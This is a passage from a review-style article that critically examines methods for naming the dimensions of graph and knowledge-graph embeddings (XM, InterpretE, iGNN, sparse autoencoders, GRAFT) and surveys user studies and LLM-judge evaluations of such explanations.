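| Dimension 2 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Degree has a higher value than clustering in both rows, by the same ratio of 4 to 3, because every row is the same list of properties multiplied by one coordinate of the node's vector. The matrix therefore cannot show that one dimension tracks degree and another tracks clustering. Degree would still have the higher value if we replaced the node's vector with random positive numbers.

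The same problem affects a comparison with GNNExplainer on PubMed. Shafi and colleagues ranked 500 word features by averaging each column of a paper's matrix, and found that the top 25 overlapped with GNNExplainer's. But their formula makes this ranking depend only on the paper's own word values, so the overlap may just mean that both methods pick words the paper contains.

We have to compare many nodes to find out what a dimension tracks. *Towards Understanding and Evaluating Structural Node Embeddings* (2021) does this for whole vectors, by correlating a node's properties with those of its five nearest neighbours in the embedding space. Most of the embeddings designed to capture structure preserved degree and PageRank well and clustering less well. LINE, one of the four embedding methods that Shafi and colleagues used, captured structural properties poorly, so its dimensions may have no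 good names based on those properties.

The names also depend on which properties the analyst chooses. Shafi and colleagues embedded a karate club's friendship network and compared its instructor, its president and a random student. With the seven structural properties, the instructor resembled the president, since both have many links. The instructor resembled the student instead when the properties were distances to four chosen members.

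### What XM adds to training

The XM training framework adds two penalties to an embedding method's usual loss. The sparsity penalty sums the absolute values of the entries in each node's Explain matrix, and the orthogonality penalty discourages overlap between the matrix's rows. The penalties are meant to give each dimension a short, distinct list of properties.

The printed formulas don't achieve this. For one node, the total of the absolute entries is

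( Σ_j |f_j| / ‖f‖ ) · ( Σ_i |y_i| / ‖y‖ )

The properties are fixed during training, so training can lower this number only by concentrating the node's vector on fewer coordinates. The properties cancel in the product of rows i and j, leaving y_i y_j / ‖y‖². Both penalties make the vectors sparser, but neither encourages a dimension to match degree or clustering. Shafi and colleagues also rescale the matrix to run from 0 to 1, which may bring back some dependence on the properties.

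They measure success by the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which tends to be low when a few simple patterns make up the matrix. In their abstract, they call minimising it a key aspect of XM, but the training loss penalises it only indirectly, through sparsity and orthogonality penalties, which they chose because these gave them more control. On a network of emails, the nuclear norm for SDNE, another of the four methods, fell from about 8 to 1.8 with the sparsity penalty alone, 2.1 with the orthogonality penalty alone and 1.6 with both.

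Shafi and colleagues conclude that two simple patterns can now approximate a matrix that used to take eight. But a matrix with seven columns never takes more than seven patterns. By their formula, one pattern is enough, and the nuclear norm is always exactly 1. The reported values must therefore come from the rescaling and probably reflect the size of the rescaled entries, so they are not good evidence that the dimensions became easier to understand.

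Shafi and colleagues tested link prediction with four embedding methods on six networks and found only a small loss of accuracy. An earlier version of the paper, *Generating Human Understandable Explanations for Node Embeddings* (2024), reports an AUC within 2% of the original methods' on average, and the journal version describes the loss as marginal. The researchers had set the penalties to reduce the nuclear norm as far as possible, so weaker penalties might lower accuracy less.

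Researchers have tried other ways to train readable dimensions. *Inducing Interpretability in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017) adds outside information about entities. In *Disentangled and Self-Explainable Node Representation Learning*, Piaggesi, Panisson and Khosla (2024) train node embeddings to provide an explanation for each dimension. They report that these embeddings still preserve the graph's structure.

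### Turning vectors into named scores

A knowledge graph already contains properties that people understand, such as where someone was born. In *Towards Interpretable Embeddings*, Jain, Domingues and colleagues use these properties to convert an existing embedding into a short vector with named coordinates. For each chosen property, which they call an aspect, their method InterpretE looks for a matching direction in the embedding space instead of trying to name the original dimensions.

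For each class of entity, such as people or films, they chose aspects by taking the most common relations and the most common values of each relation. They avoided relations with fewer than 100 entities, and dropped "plays for" because 87.65% of its facts duplicated "is affiliated to". They also grouped values, for example by replacing a city of birth with its country or continent. Each aspect became a yes-or-no label, such as "born in Europe". When they asked a language model to suggest aspects instead, its answers were inconsistent.

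For each aspect, InterpretE trains a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates the entities with the aspect from those without it by a flat boundary. An entity's new coordinate is its signed distance from the boundary:

u′ = w · u + b

where u is the entity's vector, and training sets w and b. In the family example, Ben is at (1, 2) and Clara at (1, 1). If the aspect is "is a parent", an SVM might learn w = (0, 2) and b = −3. Ben then scores 1 and Clara scores −1, so Ben is on the parents' side. Rotating the embedding doesn't affect these scores, because w rotates with it. This solves the problem of arbitrary axes.

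Jain and colleagues measure alignment in two ways. The first is Cohen's κ, which compares the SVM's answers with the true labels for the 20% of entities left out of its training:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of correct answers and p_e is the share expected by chance. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and chance would give 80%, κ is 0.5. The second measure, simtop10, is the average share of an entity's ten nearest neighbours that match it on the chosen aspects. These are some of the results for ComplEx, the first five on Yago3-10, a graph made up mostly of facts about people, and the last two on FB15k-237:

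| Entities and aspects | κ | simtop10, original | simtop10, InterpretE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: gender | 0.99 | 0.068 | 0.079 |
| People: born in Europe, Asia or North America | 0.90 | 0.831 | 0.979 |
| Scientists: six prizes | 0.98 | 0.578 | 0.972 |
| People: six occupations | 0.74 | 0.662 | 0.938 |
| People: gender, three continents, five occupations | 0.84 | 0.345 | 0.621 |
| Organisations: five countries | 0.79 | 0.768 | 0.960 |
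| Films: five genres | 0.70 | 0.213 | 0.753 |

The κ scores show that simple directions in the embedding space capture many familiar properties, but some of the published examples score well above the average. With three aspects on Yago3-10, κ averaged 0.49 to 0.63 across five embedding models, whereas the example with three continents scored 0.84 to 0.94. Most of these facts were probably in the embeddings' training data, so a high κ shows that a vector retains a known fact but doesn't show that it can be used to predict a missing one.

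The improvement in simtop10 is less informative. InterpretE discards everything except the chosen aspects, so entities that share those aspects end up close together. The score also covers all entities, including the 80% used to train the SVMs.

The gender scores are strangely low for a property that the SVM identifies almost perfectly, probably because of missing data. In a reply to reviewers, Jain and colleagues mention that only about 7% of the people in Yago3-10 have a recorded gender. All five models score exactly 0.079, which may be close to the highest possible score if everyone else counts as a mismatch. Scores for different aspects are therefore not comparable.

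Jain and colleagues intend InterpretE's vectors to complement the originals, so they did not test them on link prediction, and any loss of accuracy is unmeasured. The new coordinates describe an entity but don't explain a prediction, which still comes from all the dimensions of the original embedding.

### Describing a vector with words

Text attached to a graph offers a larger vocabulary than a list of relations. *Interpreting node embedding with text-labeled graphs* (Serra, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses Amazon reviews, with customers and products as nodes and each review as a link between them. Its model, iGNN, learns the node vectors and a description of them together, so, like XM, it trains a new embedding.

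iGNN assigns each customer to a mixture of 50 customer clusters and each product to a mixture of 30 product clusters. Every pair of clusters has its own distribution of words. The probability of using word v to describe customer i is

p(v | x_i) = (1/L) Σ_k Σ_l θ_ik β_klv

where x_i is the customer's vector, θ_ik is the customer's share in cluster k, β_klv is the probability of the word for customer cluster k and product cluster l, and L is the number of product clusters. Suppose a customer belongs 70% to one cluster and 30% to another, and "stroller" has an average probability of 0.04 in the first and 0.01 in the second. The word's probability for this customer is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.01, or 0.031. The 15 most probable words form the explanation.

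The words describe the vector as a whole and don't name the 200 original dimensions. The clusters can be easier to name. In the pet supplies data, one cluster of word distributions favoured "filter", "turtle", "pump" and "algae", and Serra and colleagues recognised its topic as aquariums. Another favoured "hair", "brush" and "fur", which suggests grooming. A surrogate could use a customer's cluster shares as features once someone had named the clusters and checked the names.

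Serra and colleagues compared iGNN's rating predictions with those of seven other methods on 12 product categories. iGNN had the lowest error in seven categories, tied for the lowest in two and was beaten in three. This suggests that a model can predict ratings well even when its vectors are described in text. But they don't report iGNN's accuracy without the text, so the text's effect on accuracy is unknown. Each training batch took about 30 times longer with the text.

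Each description's score measured how much its 15 words overlapped with the words in the node's own reviews, rescaled so that the best node in the data gets 1. One pet product scored 0.943, but only nine of the 15 words appeared in the product's list of 25, an unscaled overlap of 0.29. Those nine included "good", "thing" and "look". The model also doesn't account for whether reviewers liked what they mentioned, so "filter" could describe a customer who loves aquarium filters or one who dislikes them.

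### Several properties in one direction

All these names assume that different properties occupy different directions. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, tested this with artificial graphs that contained triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons. A GNN had to detect two combinations, triangle with hexagon and square with pentagon. They then trained one linear classifier per shape on the GNN's vectors and compared the classifiers' directions.

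The vectors had 16 coordinates, enough to give each of the four shapes its own direction. The table shows how often at least two shapes had nearly the same or nearly opposite directions (an absolute cosine above 0.9). GCN is Kipf and Welling's network, and GIN sums neighbours' vectors without averaging them. Each graph's vector was either the average of its nodes' vectors (mean pooling) or their highest value on each coordinate (max pooling).

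| Network | Nodes, mean pooling | Nodes, max pooling | Whole graph, mean pooling | Whole graph, max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8% | 78.8% | 44.9% | 20.2% |
| GAT | 64.1% | 63.0% | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| GIN | 44.4% | 41.2% | 1.1% | 9.2% |

In the nodes' vectors, the directions for triangles and squares usually overlapped, as did those for pentagons and hexagons. Pertl and colleagues explain that a GNN detects shapes of similar size through many of the same short walks that return to their starting point. If someone named the triangle direction "is in a triangle", nodes in squares would score highly on it too. Many of these networks still classified the graphs accurately, so good predictions don't guarantee separate directions. The shapes were artificial and closely related, so attributes such as a person's gender and country of birth may overlap much less.

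A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such mixtures without a list of properties. It rewrites each vector as a combination of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual training objective:

minimise the average of ‖x − dec(enc(x))‖² + λ ‖enc(x)‖₁

The encoder, enc, turns the vector x into a longer list of activations, and the decoder, dec, rebuilds x from them. The second term pushes most activations to zero. A vector of 200 numbers might become a list of 2,000, of which only ten are nonzero. Someone then looks at the nodes that activate each entry and tries to find what they have in common.

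Researchers have begun to apply this to graphs. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) decomposes the node embeddings of GraphCast, a GNN-based weather forecasting model. The raw coordinates are unreadable when plotted on a world map, but the paper reports that some of the learned features match recognisable physical patterns. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compresses 256-number embeddings of molecules into 128 sparse factors and correlates these with chemical properties such as polarity. Using fewer factors than the original embedding has dimensions makes it harder to separate properties that share dimensions.

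*Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* may be the closest parallel to work on entity embeddings. It splits the vectors of whole documents into features and finds these features more interpretable than those from inside a language model. Jain and colleagues suggest trying sparse autoencoders on knowledge graph embeddings, but no published test seems to exist yet.

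Work on language models gives two reasons to be cautious about naming features. The title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) implies that a good interpretability score doesn't prove that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Anyone who names features of a graph embedding should therefore run the same procedure on an untrained embedding. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders can work well even when their features aren't reproducible, so a named feature may disappear when someone retrains the autoencoder, which would make the name of little use.

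### Fitting a surrogate to named directions

InterpretE's directions could supply a LIME-style surrogate with readable features. To explain why an embedding ranks a person highly for some job, the procedure would be:

1. Find a direction for each aspect, and check on held-out entities that it identifies the aspect.
2. Add noise to the person's vector, and record where each copy lies along every named direction.
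3. Record the embedding's score for each copy.
4. Fit a sparse linear model that predicts the score from these positions.

With DistMult, we can work out the result exactly. If the relation and the tail are fixed, the score is g · h, where h is the person's vector and g_i = r_i t_i. Suppose the embedding has two dimensions, g is (0.8, 0.6), and the direction for "born in Europe" is (1, 0). If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the surrogate gives "born in Europe" a coefficient of 0.8 and has an R² of 0.64. The remaining 36% of the variance in the score comes from the second dimension, which has no name.

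In a real embedding, the unnamed share could be much larger. Nine random directions in a 200-dimensional space would account for only 4.5% of the variation on average (9/200). A surrogate with nine named aspects needs an R² well above 0.045 before we can learn much about the prediction from those names.

A high R² doesn't prove that the names are right either. Suppose we add the aspect "speaks French" and its direction is (0.8, 0.6), the same as g. Its coefficient is then 1, the coefficient of "born in Europe" falls from 0.8 to 0, and R² is 1. The earlier 0.8 came only from the overlap between the two directions. "Speaks French" might in turn stand in for a property that nobody included.

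To choose between two names, we can look for entities that have one property but not the other. For example, French speakers born in Canada should score high on a direction that tracks language and low on one that tracks birth in Europe. If the graph has few such people, the SVM had little data to learn the difference from, and we can't tell from the graph which name is right.

When two named directions almost coincide, as those for triangles and squares did, noise moves the vector along both. The lasso may then give all the weight to either name, much as HSIC Lasso chooses arbitrarily between duplicate words. Combining the two names into one, such as "is in a short loop", would be more honest.

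### Who can understand the names

Even a correct name for a dimension may help only some readers. Suppose a bank freezes an account, and the explanation is "high PageRank". A fraud analyst may know that this means many well-connected accounts link to it, and can check whether the account belongs to a criminal or a popular shop, but the customer probably doesn't know what PageRank is.

Some names for structural features are easy to put in everyday words. *Explaining Node Embeddings* gives the example of a person with a high degree, who is someone with many friends. The spread of a node's personalised PageRank has no everyday equivalent, and a long definition would defeat the purpose of a short explanation.

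InterpretE's aspects are easier for most people to understand because they come from statements such as "born in Europe". A structural name can still be more useful to a developer. If a recommendation model favours products mainly because they have many reviews, a developer can see the problem from the label "high degree" but might miss it if the label is "aquariums".

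## What has been tested with people

Researchers can test in several ways whether a bank customer can use an explanation such as "high PageRank". One is to ask the customer to predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two versions of this task. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new case. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case and its output, then predict the output for an altered copy. Researchers can also ask people to spot a fault in a model, choose the most accurate of several models, or make a decision with a model's help.

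Someone who predicts a model perfectly may still follow its bad advice, and whether people like an explanation is a separate outcome. Knab and colleagues note that many papers on LIME ask people to rate explanations, and they call for more consistent and scientific user studies. Some work on graphs has involved no outside readers. GraphLIME's users were simulated, and Polleti and Cozman inspected KELIX's explanations themselves.

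### LIME on tables, text and images

The best evidence that LIME helps people predict a model's outputs is not strong, and it comes from one table of census data. Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models predicted either people's income from the table or whether a film review was positive. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. The model was wrong on half of the cases, so students couldn't succeed just by giving the true answer.

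The study covered five methods. Anchor gives a rule under which the prediction usually stays the same, Prototype shows a similar example, Decision Boundary shows edits that would change the prediction, and Composite combines these three with LIME. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with both kinds of simulation pooled, and the average rating out of 7:

| Method | Census: change | Census: rating | Reviews: change | Reviews: rating |
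|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.25 | 5.36 | +0.99 | 4.78 |
| Anchor | +5.01 | 4.99 | +1.71 | 3.86 |
| Prototype | +1.68 | 4.20 | +3.68 | 4.45 |
| Decision Boundary | +5.27 | 4.61 | −1.93 | 3.85 |
| Composite | +0.33 | 5.10 | +3.80 | 4.47 |

Only LIME's result on the census data is statistically significant (p = 0.014). With ten comparisons, there is about a 13% chance that at least one would have a p-value this low even if no method helped. The study also doesn't establish that LIME works better on tables than on text, because the 10-point gap between its two results has a margin of error of about 13 points.

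Students' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to usefulness. Students rated Composite second highest on the census data, where it hardly changed their accuracy. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better after seeing explanations they rated highly, although a modest link remained possible.

One of the film reviews shows how LIME can fail on text. The model rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive. LIME's explanation had a constant term of 0.91 and weights smaller than 0.04 for five words. The altered review replaced three of those words. According to LIME's weights, this should have lowered the score by at most 0.12, but the model's prediction became negative. A student who understood the explanation perfectly would have given the wrong answer, so the error came from the surrogate.

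In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose the best of three image classifiers, with accuracies of 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%. All three gave the same answers for the images shown, so people had to judge by the explanations alone. The researchers picked images for which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations. Even so, people who saw LIME explanations chose correctly 36% of the time at first and 32% after rereading the material for 15 minutes, when guessing would give 33%.

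This group had only five people. The scores are consistent with each person making five choices, so the drop is probably one answer out of 25. Before rereading, they rated the explanations' usefulness at 5.40 out of 7, although they were choosing at about chance level. Another five people discussed LIME with a general-purpose chatbot, and their score rose from 36% to 44%, or two more correct answers.

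*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature importance scores, which LIME gives, with two kinds of counterfactual explanation and with no explanation. A point counterfactual gives one set of changed values that would alter the prediction, and an interval counterfactual gives ranges of such values. Only interval counterfactuals significantly improved both how well people understood the model and how much trust they showed in it.

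### GRAFT: turning feature scores into sentences

Sahoo and Mishra (2026), in *GRAFT*, describe what a GNN looks for in a whole class of nodes, such as papers on reinforcement learning. Their method has four steps:

1. Pick ten varied nodes from the class. The first is the one nearest the centre of the class in the GNN's embedding space, and each later one is the node farthest from those already chosen.
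2. Score every feature of each node with integrated gradients, a method that measures how the class's score responds as the features grow from zero to their real values.
3. Average the absolute scores over the ten nodes, and rank the features.
4. Give a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the name of the class, some background on the dataset and the top 15 features with their scores. It writes a short rule and then revises it once.

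For feature i of node x, the score in step 2 is

IG_i = x_i ∫₀¹ ∂f_c(αx, G)/∂x_i dα

where f_c is the GNN's score for class c, G is the graph, and α runs from 0 (no features) to 1 (the real features). The scores of all features add up to the difference between the GNN's output for the real node and for an empty one.

Step 3 discards the direction of each effect. A word that lowers the class's score by 0.5 gets the same importance as a word that raises it by 0.5, so the language model could describe both as typical of the class.

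Sahoo and Mishra tested the rankings by planting a false clue, a feature present in about 95% of one class's nodes and 5% of all others, and retraining the GNN. GRAFT ranked the clue in the top three in all 11 combinations of dataset and GNN, and first in nine. Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge that counting features would also have found it. The rankings were less consistent across training runs. The top 20 features had an average overlap of 0.43 on Cora and 0.19 on CiteSeer, so a rule may describe only one trained network.

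In Sahoo and Mishra's evaluation, graduate students and collaborators volunteered to rate 34 rules, but the number of raters is not reported. Raters saw the dataset name, the class name, the class's top five features and the rule. They scored each rule from 1 to 5 on accuracy (whether it described the class correctly), specificity (whether it distinguished the class from others), completeness (whether it covered the key features) and actionability (whether it would help someone audit the GNN).

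| Dataset | Rules | Accuracy | Specificity | Completeness | Actionability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 4.48 | 4.19 | 4.29 | 4.23 |
| CiteSeer | 6 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 4.33 | 4.17 |
| PubMed | 3 | 4.57 | – | – | 4.38 |
| Amazon Photo | 8 | 4.79 | – | – | 4.52 |
| Amazon Computers | 10 | 4.59 | – | – | 4.46 |

The raters liked the rules, but nobody asked them to predict a GNN's output or find the planted clue. The accuracy question is also about the class rather than the GNN, and a language model can describe reinforcement learning papers correctly from the class name alone.

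The scores fit this worry. According to the notes on the results, PubMed, Photo and Computers have no scores for specificity or completeness because their features were anonymous numbers. Yet their rules scored higher on accuracy than those for Cora and CiteSeer. If the language model was given only numbers, it must have taken the rules' content from the class names and the background text. However, the paper contradicts these notes elsewhere by describing all five datasets as having readable features. Rules written from shuffled features would have been a useful control, which Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge they did not include.

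Sahoo and Mishra report that raters were within one point of each other 86.9% of the time. But 93% of the ratings were 4 or 5, so two ratings picked at random would both be 4 or 5, and therefore within one point of each other, about 86% of the time (0.93²). Measures that correct for chance agreement were close to zero. Sahoo and Mishra attribute this to the high quality of the rules, which left little variation to agree on. Even if they are right, we can't use the ratings to tell which rules are better.

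### Clearer or only more persuasive?

Some of GRAFT's published rules include claims that a list of features could not support. The prompt lists the features of one class, but the rules often compare classes. For example, the rule for probabilistic methods includes the claim that the rule learning class has no probability-specific terms. Unless the background text included the other classes' features, the language model had no data for this comparison. Another rule includes "decision tree" as a leading feature on Cora, where each feature is a single word. Readers can't tell which parts of such a rule come from the GNN.

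In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven visual explanations, including a LIME plot, with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The experiment did not test whether people understood the models better, and Truss and colleagues accept that an illusion of understanding could explain the result.

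The text also added information that wasn't in the plots. For a heatmap of a faulty circuit board, it included a result from an earlier study, in which such heatmaps raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This is a reason to trust heatmaps in general, but it doesn't help anyone understand this one. Perceived understanding rose more for the circuit board than for any other example. People also spent only about 5% longer on pages with text, a difference that could be due to chance, so many may have skimmed the text.

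Fluent rewriting can remove useful information too. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a language model predict how another model would answer a second question about a passage, given an explanation of its first answer. A plain template that quoted the most important sentence raised the share of exact matches by 10 to 17 percentage points. When a language model rewrote the selected evidence more fluently, the gain was only about 2 points. Quoting single words changed the share by at most about one point in either direction. No people took part, and the task was reading comprehension, but the last result suggests that GraphLIME's explanations, which are lists of single words, may also be of little help.

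Rewording an explanation can't show what an unlabeled feature means. A language model given only "word_42" can repeat the number in a sentence, which adds nothing, or guess a meaning from the class name, which is worse because the guess looks like a finding about the GNN.

### Language models in place of human judges

*LP-DIXIT* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2025) uses a language model to evaluate explanations of link predictions. The language model predicts the link prediction model's answer once without the explanation and once with it. *GRainsaCK* (2025), a software library that includes the method, calls the difference between the two results forward simulatability variation. An explanation counts as helpful if the language model predicts the answer correctly only when given the explanation.

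Barile and colleagues report that the judge's results agreed overall with users' evaluations, and that single-fact explanations worked best. The link prediction model may not have relied on that fact alone, however. In Lonardi and colleagues' retraining tests, the prediction usually still ranked first after one fact was deleted. A single fact can be enough for a judge to guess the model's answer, even if the model would have reached that answer without it.

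A judge may also know the answer already. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models act as judges and predict the outputs of text classifiers, on cases that the classifiers got wrong half the time. A judge that always gave the correct label would match the classifier 50% of the time. Given only the task description and class names, judges matched it more than 70% of the time on several datasets, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations, including LIME's, added only a little for three of the four judges, and the fourth showed the reverse pattern.

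Hiding the class names created a different problem, because the best explanation was then one that revealed the hidden name, for example by linking "Class_0" to "surgeon". The judge learned nothing from it about how the classifier worked.

Both problems could affect link prediction. A language model probably knows who Maria Mozart's father was without any explanation. Even if the experimenter hid the names, the tautological explanation that Leopold has the child Maria would still give the answer away. The prompt printed in *GRainsaCK* also has the judge give the answer that makes the statement true. When the link prediction model is wrong, a judge that follows this instruction may fail to match the model's answer, however good the explanation is.

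A simulated judge can show with little effort whether an explanation contains information that helps a well-informed reader guess an output, but not whether people would notice, understand or remember that information. Some of Hase and Bansal's students found it hard to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, whereas a language model has them all in its prompt. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) makes a direct check by giving people and language models the same prediction test.

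### Missing comparisons

Few studies have tested explanations of link predictions with people. *User Scored Evaluation of Non-Unique Explanations* has users score explanations for a GNN's link predictions, because one prediction can have several correct explanations. Kumar-Singh and colleagues also mention time-consuming user research, citing a 2020 work by Bianchi and colleagues. Apart from the user evaluations behind LP-DIXIT, there seems to be no published experiment on whether paths or rules help people predict what an embedding will do, although one could easily have been missed.

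The most important gap is that no published study seems to have shown people the same prediction explained by latent dimensions, by labelled features and by paths. Polleti and Cozman's argument that "Dimension 123" means nothing to most people hardly needs an experiment, but we don't know how much better people would do with labels, or whether paths would help more. There also seems to be no test of GraphLIME's word lists with real users, or of whether people predict a GNN's output better from GRAFT's sentences than from the list of features behind them.

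Such an experiment should include some wrong explanations, to check whether people use the content. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) has a suitable design, in which people predict a classifier's output from heatmaps that cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the region that determines the class. For a knowledge graph, the experimenter could train the embedding on an invented family, so that people couldn't answer from what they already know about a real family such as the Mozarts.
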